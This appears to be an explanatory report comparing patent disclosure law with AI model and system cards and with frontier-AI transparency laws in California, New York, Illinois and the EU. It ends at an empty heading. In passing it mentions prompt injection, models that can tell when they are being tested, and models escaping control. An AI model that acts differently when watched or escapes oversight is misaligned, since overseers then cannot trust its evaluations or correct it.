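# Do mandated technical disclosures help outsiders understand AI systems?

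## The documents, their readers and what understanding would mean

A mandated technical disclosure is a public explanation of a technology that the law requires its maker to give. Patents are the oldest large example. Since the eighteenth century, inventors who want a patent have had to publish a description of their invention. AI companies now publish documents about the models they release, some by choice and some because newer laws require it. In both cases, the expectation is that a competent outsider who reads the document will understand what it describes. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades measuring how well patents meet that expectation, and their findings help in judging whether the AI documents do.

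On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Suppose a hospital's computing manager wants to use Fable to sort the staff's incoming email. The manager wants to know whether Fable would follow instructions that a stranger had hidden in a message (an attack that security researchers call prompt injection).

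Anthropic published a system card with the model, a long report on its abilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that takes readers through the card, lists a section on prompt injection among its contents. But test results describe the attacks that testers tried, and the hospital's inbox will receive others. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI told readers to weigh the results alongside the failures that remain and the signs that the model can tell when someone is testing it. Can the manager predict what Fable will do any better after reading the card than before?

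### The patent bargain

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, for about twenty years in the United States. In return, the inventor has to teach the public how the invention works. The US Supreme Court has called this teaching "the quid pro quo of the right to exclude". Chien (2016), in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, treats this exchange as the conventional justification for the patent system.

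Fromer (2009), in *Patent Disclosure*, traces the bargain to an English case of 1778, *Liardet v. Johnson*. The judge, Lord Mansfield, held that the inventor must describe the invention well enough to teach a craftsman to make it as well as the inventor could, so that the public would benefit when the patent expired. Older systems had relied more on the object than on the text. Venice required a successful demonstration before it granted a patent. Early American examiners could ask for a small-scale model, and Chien reports that they got one for about half of the patents they issued. By 1880 written descriptions had replaced models, and today an inventor can patent something without ever having built it.

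A modern patent consists mainly of a specification and claims. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it, often with drawings. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Patent law judges the description by an imagined reader, the skilled person, who knows the basics of the field and has ordinary skill in it. The specification must let this person make and use everything claimed without undue experimentation, a rule known as enablement. US law separately requires a written description showing that the inventor possessed the invention.

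Real readers of patents have different purposes. Some want to copy the invention once the patent expires, while others want to improve on it or design around it, which means reaching the same result without infringing. Fromer points out that lawyers read the same pages to find the limits of the owner's rights, and that the technical and legal content are mixed together. In one patent that Chien quotes, a slice of bread is described as "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface", wording that a baker would not use.

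### Model cards, system cards and released models

The AI documents have a shorter history. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model. They were worried that serious errors had come to light only after companies put their systems into use. For example, work started by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher and affected user, exposed that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. A model card would state the model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope, how developers tested it, and how its performance varies between groups of people and conditions. The paper included example cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

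Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would serve seven kinds of reader, from model developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions. It is doubtful that one short document can serve them all. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than they suit the people affected. The original proposal also accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and it explicitly did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques. The model card differs fundamentally from a patent specification because it was not designed to let a reader reproduce the model.

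System cards grew out of a complaint that the model is the wrong unit to describe. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta argued that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a document about the model alone misses much of it. The Claude releases support this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers one model in two configurations, and Mythos may allow a request that Fable's safeguards block. Users could not learn from a description of the shared model whether such a request would be blocked.

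The name "system card" covers different kinds of document. As Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe the field in 2025, Meta had 22 cards explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show. OpenAI and Anthropic used the term for technical reports on their most capable models. Microsoft put similar content into "Transparency Notes", and Google relied mostly on model cards. These documents had no standard structure, which makes it hard to compare one company's product with another's.

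Some developers go further and release the model itself, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the code that runs them. Like the small-scale models in the old patent office, and unlike a written specification, this gives the recipient a working object to run and take apart. It does not always come with an explanation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that by mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held more than 1.7 million of them, and that over half of the repositories had incomplete documentation. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a voluntary scheme for classifying releases, lists model cards and data cards (summaries of a dataset's contents and collection) among the components of an open release. It requires an open licence for each card but only recommends what the card should cover.

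| Disclosure | Who produces it | Main intended readers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent specification | The inventor, usually through a lawyer | Skilled people in the field; lawyers and courts | A condition of getting a patent |
| Model card | The model's developer | Developers, buyers, policymakers, affected people | Began as a voluntary practice |
| System card | The company releasing the system | Safety specialists, regulators, business users | Began as a voluntary practice; can serve as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires for a new frontier model |
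| Released code and weights | The model's developer | Engineers and researchers | The developer's choice |

### Rebuilding, predicting, explaining

People who call for transparency often mean different things by it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven definitions of the word. One concerns reproducing a system's performance, another making its functions and limits comprehensible to the people concerned, and another explaining how it works. Three levels of understanding roughly match these three definitions, and it helps to define each level by what a reader can do.

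- **Rebuilding** is making the system again, with the same performance, from what its maker has disclosed.
- **Predicting** is saying in advance what the system will do in a situation whose outcome the reader has not seen. A document helps with this only if readers predict better with it than without it.
- **Explaining** is saying why the system did what it did: which part of it, or of the way its maker produced it, would have changed the outcome had it been different.

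The three tend to come together when a device is simple. The bread in Chien's example is part of a sealed, crustless sandwich in which peanut butter on both slices surrounds the jelly. A cook who reads the patent can make the sandwich, predict that the bread will stay dry in a lunchbox, and explain that the peanut butter keeps the jelly away from it. The cook can also tell that without one layer of peanut butter, the jelly would soak into that slice. A page or two is enough because the sandwich has few parts and the reader already knows how each of them behaves.

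If a developer releases a language model's weights and code, an engineer with suitable hardware can run an exact copy the same day. (Making the model afresh is harder because it also takes the training data and the training method.) But the engineer cannot tell how the model will respond to a new message by reading the billions of numbers in its weights, and has to run the model to find out. Even after seeing the response, the engineer may not know why the model gave it. Mei and colleagues note that in many cases experts do not know precisely how such systems turn an input into an output. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may predict quite well which requests it will refuse, without ever having heard of weights.

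So success at one level is poor evidence of success at another. A document could contain everything a rival needs to rebuild a model without helping the hospital manager at all, or it could give her a useful forecast without revealing any details of the training.

### How far the patent comparison goes

Patents are a useful comparison for AI documents because the duty to disclose is old and courts enforce it. A court can invalidate a patent whose specification explains too little. But enforcement is incomplete. Fromer argues that the US patent office regularly grants patents that fail the disclosure rules, and that a challenge after the grant generally has to wait for an infringement suit, which most patents never face. Patents also have a much longer record than AI documents, which are still new, so researchers have been able to study whether engineers read patents, whether they learn anything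 from them, and what happens when the law changes the date of publication.

The comparison is weaker for readers. Most technical readers of patents want to build a copy, an improvement or a way around the invention, whereas most outside readers of a system card, like the manager with her inbox, want to predict how the system will behave. Patent law's central test is whether a reader could rebuild the invention from the document, and a document that fully passed that test might still do little to help them make those predictions.

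Inventors and AI developers also differ in what they know about their own products. An inventor generally chose the parts of a device and can say what each is for. When a patent teaches badly, people often suspect that the inventor held something back, and Chien lists withheld details among the patent system's problems. A language model's developer chooses the training data and the method, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Mei and colleagues hold that a learning system's behaviour fundamentally follows from its training data, which the original model card allowed developers to leave out. They add that a developer may need better methods of explanation before honest disclosure is possible. An AI document can therefore fall short because the company is withholding information or because it doesn't have it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

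### The case against mandated disclosure

Some legal scholars would expect little from any of these documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, surveyed the evidence on disclosures to borrowers, patients and consumers and concluded that the technique chronically fails. They argue that too many steps must all go right. Lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must assemble and present it properly, and readers must notice, read, understand and use it. In their view, simplifying the forms does not solve the problem, because the decisions themselves remain complex.

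*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) also describes an accumulation problem, in which each disclosure competes with all the others for a reader's attention. Its example is an American mortgage form that a federal agency redesigned with great care. The form scored well in testing, but at a real closing it is one of at least 50 forms.

System cards look vulnerable on both counts. The post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the card for that earlier release at 319 pages, and its writer, who reads these cards regularly, glossed over the parts that had changed little since the last few. If even a regular reader does that, a hospital manager is unlikely to read much of the card. But the critique is aimed specifically at standard information given to an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who regularly make a kind of decision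 become expert at it, and that very simple information, such as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, can work.

Other scholars think the verdict is too sweeping. In *TMI?*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, Bubb (2015) argues that each disclosure should be judged on its own evidence. He cites a study of salad dressings by the economist Alan Mathios. Before the United States required nutrition labels, makers typically labelled their low-fat dressings but not their fatty ones. After labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Shoppers had apparently not inferred that an unlabelled dressing was high in fat, so the mandate gave them information that the market had not.

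Disclosure can also change how the disclosing company behaves. Craswell separates disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that push sellers to make better ones. An essay in The Regulatory Review reports that large water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent after they had to publish contaminant levels, although customers could do little to switch supplier. If system cards make companies test more carefully, that is a real benefit, but it is not evidence that outsiders understand the model, since a law could improve testing without improving their understanding.

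The reply most directly relevant to AI is that experts can read disclosures on other people's behalf. Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, made this argument about chemical hazards in The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad* (2015). Few residents can interpret a factory's report of its toxic releases, but they can turn to campaign groups and other specialists who can. Howland adds that companies were generally unwilling to reveal these figures until the law required it, and that many had not even collected them. Mowshowitz is one such expert reader for system cards, and he reads them critically. One of his headings complains that readers are being gaslit about one of the risks from autonomous models.

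Ben-Shahar answers that intermediaries largely substitute for mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for restaurants, where a critic can eat the food. It is partly true of AI, since anyone can put questions to Fable and publish the replies. But it fails for whatever outsiders cannot examine directly, such as the training data, the tests Anthropic ran before release and, for those without access to Mythos, how that model behaves. Experts must rely on what the company publishes about these, and so must everyone who relies on the experts.

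## What patent law and AI law ask of a disclosure

An outside expert can work only with what a company publishes. The law determines some of what that includes, and sets the standard a court or regulator uses to judge whether the company has published enough. Under patent law, the test is what a skilled person could do after reading the specification. The new AI laws mostly list topics that a document must cover, and require very little about what a reader should be able to do with it.

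### Enablement

The enablement rule comes from section 112(a) of the US Patent Act, which requires a patent specification to describe the invention in "such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a skilled person to make and use it. No specification covers every detail, so courts must decide how much work an inventor may leave to the reader. Since 1988 they have relied on *In re Wands*, a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. It lists eight factors for deciding whether the remaining experimentation is "undue": the amount of experimentation, the guidance in the specification, the presence of working examples, the nature of the invention, existing knowledge in the field, the skill of people in the field, the field's predictability, and the breadth of the claims.

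The experimentation a patent requires can be long and tedious without being undue, provided that the reader knows what to do and can expect it to work. For example, Jack Wands and his colleagues had invented a test for hepatitis B that used a particular kind of antibody, and a reader who wanted such an antibody had to produce many and screen them. The patent office thought this was too much to ask, and pointed out that the inventors had shown only 4 of their 143 promising cell lines to be suitable. The court disagreed because the inventors had fully analysed only nine of the 143, four of those nine had qualified, and people in the field routinely screened antibodies.

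The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) also concerned antibodies, but this time the patent owner lost. Certain receptors remove "bad" cholesterol from the blood. A protein called PCSK9 degrades those receptors, and an antibody that attaches to the right spot on PCSK9 can stop it. Amgen and Sanofi each developed an antibody drug that works this way and patented the antibody by its amino acid sequence. The dispute was over two more patents that Amgen obtained in 2014, which claimed every antibody that attaches to that spot and blocks PCSK9 from binding to the receptors. The trial court put the number of candidates in the millions at least.

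Amgen's specification contained the sequences of 26 such antibodies and described two methods for finding the rest. In the first, which Amgen called the roadmap, scientists generate a range of antibodies, then test which bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the right spot, and which of those block. In the second, they take an antibody that works, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test whether the result still works. The justices unanimously dismissed both as little more than "research assignments". Changing a single amino acid can alter what an antibody does, and scientists cannot always predict how. A reader of Amgen's patent would therefore know how to search for antibodies and test them, but not which others would work.

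Even Sanofi conceded that a skilled person could make the 26 antibodies, but Amgen lost because it had claimed far more than those. The court borrowed an analogy from a group of law professors, who imagined a combination lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions. An inventor finds 26 combinations that work, claims every combination that opens the lock, and tells everyone else to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work. People who follow this advice will find some, but the inventor has not taught them the combinations beyond the first 26.

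The justices drew the rule from much older cases. Samuel Morse kept his patent on the telegraph equipment he had designed but lost a claim to every use of electric current for printing characters at a distance. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a filament of carbonised paper but claimed all "fibrous or textile material", which would have covered Thomas Edison's bamboo filament. Most of those materials did not work, and Edison had found the right bamboo only after painstaking trials.

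The rule has limits. The court had earlier upheld a patent on making bricks from clay and coal dust, although the brickmaker had to adjust the proportions to the clay. And Sawyer and Man might have kept their broad claim if they had identified a quality common to fibrous materials that suited them to the purpose. A few examples can therefore be enough if the inventor can say what the successes have in common, because the reader can then pick out others that will work without trying everything.

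Amgen objected that the lower court had in effect measured how long it would take to make every antibody in the class. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this would be the wrong measure but did not think the lower court had used it. Amgen also warned that a ruling against it would destroy the incentive for breakthrough inventions, and the justices replied that it was up to Congress to weigh that concern. The decision is a little hard to reconcile with *Wands*, where it was enough that a reader could reliably obtain some antibodies of the right kind. The patent office nevertheless told its examiners in January 2024 to keep using the *Wands* factors.

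### Written description

The same sentence of the statute also requires "a written description of the invention", and patent lawyers long argued over whether this was a separate requirement. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the full Federal Circuit held that it is, and that the specification must show that the inventors possessed the invention on the day they filed. The researchers in that case had discovered how a protein called NF-κB switches on genes, and they claimed methods of reducing its activity in cells by any means. They suggested three kinds of molecule that might do this, but didn't describe a completed method for most of what they claimed. A jury upheld the patent, but the court overturned the verdict because the researchers had described a research plan and claimed its results.

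A patent specification must teach readers to make the invention (enablement) and show that the inventor had already invented it (written description). The *Ariad* court gave the example of an inventor who describes one compound but never mentions its two nearest relatives, which any chemist could make by the same process. Readers can make all three, but the specification does not show that she invented the other two. An equivalent rule for system cards would require a developer who calls a model safe to show that it had evidence for that claim at the time. A card could meet this rule without helping readers predict the model's behaviour.

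In late 2025, the Federal Circuit overturned two more jury verdicts on disclosure grounds, in consecutive weeks. *Seagen v. Daiichi Sankyo* concerned a cancer drug and *Duke University v. Sandoz* an eyelash-growth treatment, and the verdicts totaled more than $80 million. In *When Juries Don't Matter*, Crouch sees three trends in the decisions. Judges increasingly interpret a specification themselves, as they would a legal text, rather than leaving its meaning to a jury as a question of fact, as they once did. The written description and enablement requirements are merging in practice into one inquiry into whether the disclosure is adequate. And the court has grown more confident about overturning juries on both requirements.

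If Crouch is right, the skilled person is becoming even more of a legal fiction. Enablement depends on what a skilled reader could do with the patent, but courts don't test this by giving the patent to engineers. Expert witnesses argue about it, and a judge decides. So a ruling that a specification is enabling is only indirect evidence that real engineers learn from it.

In *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, Masur and Ouellette (2025) point out a central problem with the doctrine. Most patents have effectively infinite scope, because they cover any device that contains the invention plus something new. A patent on a bicycle brake covers every bicycle with that brake, including ones with parts nobody has invented yet. No inventor could disclose all of those, and the justices in *Amgen* did not explain what "full scope" means for such claims. But if courts limited patents to what inventors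 actually built, patents would be nearly worthless. Masur and Ouellette see the disclosure rules as a compromise between these extremes, and warn that gaps in the rules will help people who use generative AI claim things they never really invented. Patent law's standard is more demanding than anything in the AI laws, but its boundaries are still unclear after more than two centuries.

### A valid patent without an explanation

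Neither rule requires the inventor to understand the invention. In a 1911 case about rubber tyres, the Supreme Court held that inventors need not know or state the scientific principles behind their inventions. In *Uninformative Patents* (2017), the legal scholar Sean Seymore argues that a specification can explain how to make and use something while teaching very little about how or why it works, and that readers who want to understand the science have to look elsewhere.

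Chemists could make aspirin, for example, by following its American patent, which dates from 1900. Doctors soon learned what to expect when they gave the drug to a patient with a fever. But nobody could explain its main effects until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The patent was valid even without that explanation.

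An explanation does help an inventor who wants a broad claim. Sawyer and Man needed to find a quality common to the materials that worked, and an inventor who understands why one material works is more likely to find it. But patent law never requires an explanation. AI developers could therefore comply fully with a rule modelled on enablement by providing a recipe for building their models, without saying why the models behave as they do.

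### How patent offices treat machine learning

These rules are harder to apply to machine learning because the inventor doesn't design the finished product directly. In 2019 the US patent office asked the public whether deep-learning inventions needed more detailed disclosure, given that their weights change during training without anyone's intervention or knowledge, but it has not created a special rule for them. Under its general software guidance from the same year, an applicant who claims an invention by what it does must describe the algorithm, meaning the steps by which the program achieves the result, in enough detail to show possession of the invention. The applicant must do this even if a skilled programmer could think of a way to achieve the result.

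The European Patent Office has been more specific about training data. European law requires an application to be clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. In decision T 161/18 (2020), one of the office's boards of appeal considered a method that used a neural network to calculate aortic blood pressure from a measurement elsewhere in the body. The applicant disclosed only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board rejected the application, partly because a skilled person could not tell from this which data would train the network successfully.

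Since 2024 the office's guidelines for examiners have included that reasoning as a general instruction. If an invention's technical effect depends on particular characteristics of the training data, the applicant must disclose those characteristics unless a skilled person could work them out without undue burden. The applicant generally does not need to disclose the dataset itself.

On this point patent law requires more than the original model card proposal did. But the European rule is meant to let others rebuild the invention. An engineer who follows the specification will train a new network with different weights, and the patent office is satisfied if that network estimates blood pressure as promised. Two such networks could still give different estimates for an unusual patient, and a specification can pass the test without helping anyone predict which patients those would be.

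Patent law has a remedy for inventions that cannot be adequately explained in writing. Inventors who rely on a living cell line can deposit a sample with an approved collection, as Wands did. Releasing a model's weights would be a close equivalent, but neither office requires applicants to deposit them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, must publish a transparency report before or when they release it. The full text of the act is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

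For a smaller developer, this report has seven items, which could fit on half a page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

If a developer is large, meaning that its annual revenue including affiliates is above $500 million, its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. The framework is a separate public document that describes how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. Large developers must follow the framework they publish,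 review it every year, and give reasons when they change it materially.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The hospital manager is worried about prompt injection, which is a much smaller risk, and nothing in SB 53's list of required contents specifically required Anthropic to cover it in the system card.

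A developer can remove material from any of these documents, including a system card that serves as the report, when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Patent law has nothing so generous. An inventor who wants to keep a step secret can do so only if a skilled person could manage without it. (The statute also asks for the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 nobody has been able to invalidate a patent because the inventor left that out.)

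Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires are not made public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on incidents.

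The definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of that year, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, considers this gap a mistake.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish a compliant document, fail to report an incident, break their own framework, or make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that made such a statement reasonably and in good faith has a defence.

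### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied most of this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same contents in a transparency report as California's law and allows redaction on the same grounds. However, the amending text on the New York State Senate's website requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The most important difference may be that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider requiring developers to publish more. The office could set a higher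 standard for these documents without new legislation.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. It requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make developers easier to compare, but outsiders can verify a result only if they have access to the tests or the model, and the Act gives the public neither.

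From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in the United States. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and make them read on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor's job is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, so an auditor could approve a developer's report that lists everything the Act requires but doesn't help readers understand the system.

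More states may require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this requirement, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has actively opposed state regulation.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to three audiences. These duties have applied since August 2025. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, following a European Commission template. This summary is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether their material was used. It need not contain technical detail about how the model behaves.

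Regulators can ask for much more. Developers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which the public has no right to see. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method and the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, the computing power used, and the results of evaluations. This documentation is closer to a patent specification than any other document in these laws.

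Companies that build the model into their own products are the third audience. Developers must give them documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers who release a model openly, with its weights and architecture, do not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, and to publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15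 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | What the public gets | What only regulators or business customers get |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Transparency report; large developers' risk summaries and safety framework | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same, plus an ownership and contact statement every two years |
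| Illinois Act (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | The same, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | The same, with the ownership statement every year; the auditor also sees unredacted documents |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose duties in force) | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for regulators; separate documentation for companies building on the model |

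### Whether any AI law tests what the reader can do

None of the three American laws requires that a reader learn anything from the disclosure. A developer complies by covering the listed topics truthfully, and a regulator can check that without testing any reader's understanding. New York's phrase "in detail" governs how much a developer writes. The EU's duty to business customers comes closest to requiring that a reader learn something, because it identifies a reader and the "good understanding" that reader should gain. Another part of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. But the Act does not define a "good understanding" by anything the customer must be able to do, such as forecasting how often the model will fail in the customer's product.

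There are reasons to leave such a test out. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, in which companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. On that view, a report can be useful to the state even if the hospital manager learns nothing from it. Ziosi also treats the proper level of detail in a framework as something California still has to decide.

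An enablement rule for behaviour would also be hard to write. Patent law can use a skilled person as its standard because most fields have a settled body of ordinary skill, but nobody yet knows how well a competent reader of system cards should be able to predict a model's behaviour. An honest company could also break a strict rule by failing to pass on knowledge it did not have.

Still, without a test, a large developer can meet SB 53's requirement to summarize its assessments and their results with a result that is much less informative than it appears. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "a foundational but limited regulatory regime".

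### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a new model refused all 1,000 harmful prompts it was tested on. From this result, a reader can calculate how high the model's true failure rate could still plausibly be.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, and the developer drew the prompts independently and at random from the requests users will make, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*. If users then send 10 million similar requests, the test result is compatible with up to about 30,000 failures.

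The true number could be far lower, even zero. But a model that failed on average once in every 1,000 requests, or 10,000 times in 10 million, would still pass the test without a failure about 37 percent of the time. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure.

The assumptions favor the developer. Testers often write a few dozen basic requests and reword each one many times. If the 1,000 prompts were 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and the model responded the same way to every wording of a request, the test would amount to 50 independent trials and the upper bound would be about 6 percent.

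More importantly, the calculation doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the test. A thousand refusals of plainly worded requests give no bound on how the model will respond to a disguised one. People who want harmful answers try different approaches until one works, then reuse it and tell others, so their prompts aren't a random sample.

Amgen was in a similar position with its 26 antibodies. It had a list of cases that worked and a vast class of cases it had not examined, in a field where a small change can have unpredictable effects. If the developer's sample really is random, it has the advantage of supporting an estimate for similar requests. Amgen could not use its 26 antibodies to estimate anything about the other candidates, because it had searched for ones that worked. For dissimilar requests, the developer needs more than a count of refusals. Like Sawyer and Man, it needs a common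 quality, in this case one that shows why the model refuses and therefore where else it will refuse.

Amgen's legal position differs from an AI developer's. Amgen wanted the right to exclude everyone else from the whole class, so a court could compare what it had claimed with what it had taught and invalidate the broad claims. A developer that publishes a system card claims no exclusive right that a court could cut back. It must not mislead readers about catastrophic risk, but the statement about 1,000 prompts is true. If 1,000 prompts are too few to tell the public much, the American laws do not require the developer to run more unless it promised to in its own framework.

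## What readers find in patents, from surveys and expert readings

The skilled person of patent law is imaginary, but since the 1980s researchers have been asking real readers of patents what they learn from them. A few specialists have also read patents to judge what a competent reader could do with them. Both kinds of evidence bear on the belief, common among legal scholars, that engineers learn almost nothing from patents.

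### The case that patents teach little

In *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*, Roin (2005) questioned how well patents disclose inventions. Chien credits a 2008 article by another law professor, Mark Lemley, with popularising the idea that nobody reads patents.

The sceptics first blame the writing, because lawyers draft patents for other lawyers and a vague description often serves the owner better than a clear one. In 1966 the US Supreme Court complained of a highly developed art of drafting claims so that they "disclose as little useful information as possible". Lemley also objects to the delay, according to the blog post *Is Disclosure a Justification for Maintaining the Patent System?* (2013). The patent office publishes an application only after 18 months, and a grant takes years, so readers see the field as it stood two or three years ago at best.

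American law also gives engineers a reason not to read patents. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists. If the infringement was egregious, a court may triple the damages and add the patent holder's legal fees, and courts have historically been much more likely to do this when the company knew about the patent. The campaign group End Software Patents reports on its page *Disclosure is unreadable* that Microsoft tells its employees not to read patents.

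An older argument would apply even if every patent were clearly written. In the 1950s the economist Fritz Machlup argued that companies prefer to keep an invention secret when they can, and patent what they expect rivals to discover anyway. On this view, the public grants exclusive rights in exchange for information it would soon have had without them.

These claims are mostly predictions about behaviour. If the sceptics are right, engineers should report that they rarely open patents, get little from them when they do, and avoid them on legal advice.

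### What companies reported

The early surveys mostly support the sceptics. In the "Yale survey" of 650 publicly traded American firms, published in 1987, patents ranked sixth of seven ways to learn about new technology, ahead only of conversations with another firm's employees. When Stuart MacDonald surveyed small and medium-sized British firms about their sources of useful information, patents ranked eighth of nine, behind customers, suppliers and trade associations.

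*R&D Spillovers, Patents and the Incentives to Innovate* (Cohen, Goto and colleagues, 2002) reports a 1994 survey of research managers at manufacturing firms, 826 in the United States and 593 in Japan. About half of the American managers said that patents had been a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project, and 62 percent said the same of scientific and technical publications. Patents ranked third in the United States, after publications and informal exchanges, and narrowly ahead of conferences and competitors' products. In Japan they ranked first and scored more than 20 percent higher than publications, which came second.

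Half of the American managers in this survey gave patents at least a moderate rating, so it is strange that scholars often cite it as evidence that scientists learn little from patents. The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that American engineers usually have better sources.

The Japanese result is harder to explain by the quality of the writing alone. Chien suggests that the difference may arise partly because readers in Japan were freer to use what they read. One study of inventions patented in the United States found that Japan had granted patents on only 42.6 percent of them, so an engineer in Japan who read about an invention was more likely to be allowed to use it than one in the United States. If this explanation is right, the value of a disclosure depends on whether readers are allowed to use it as well as on how it is written.

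### What researchers reported

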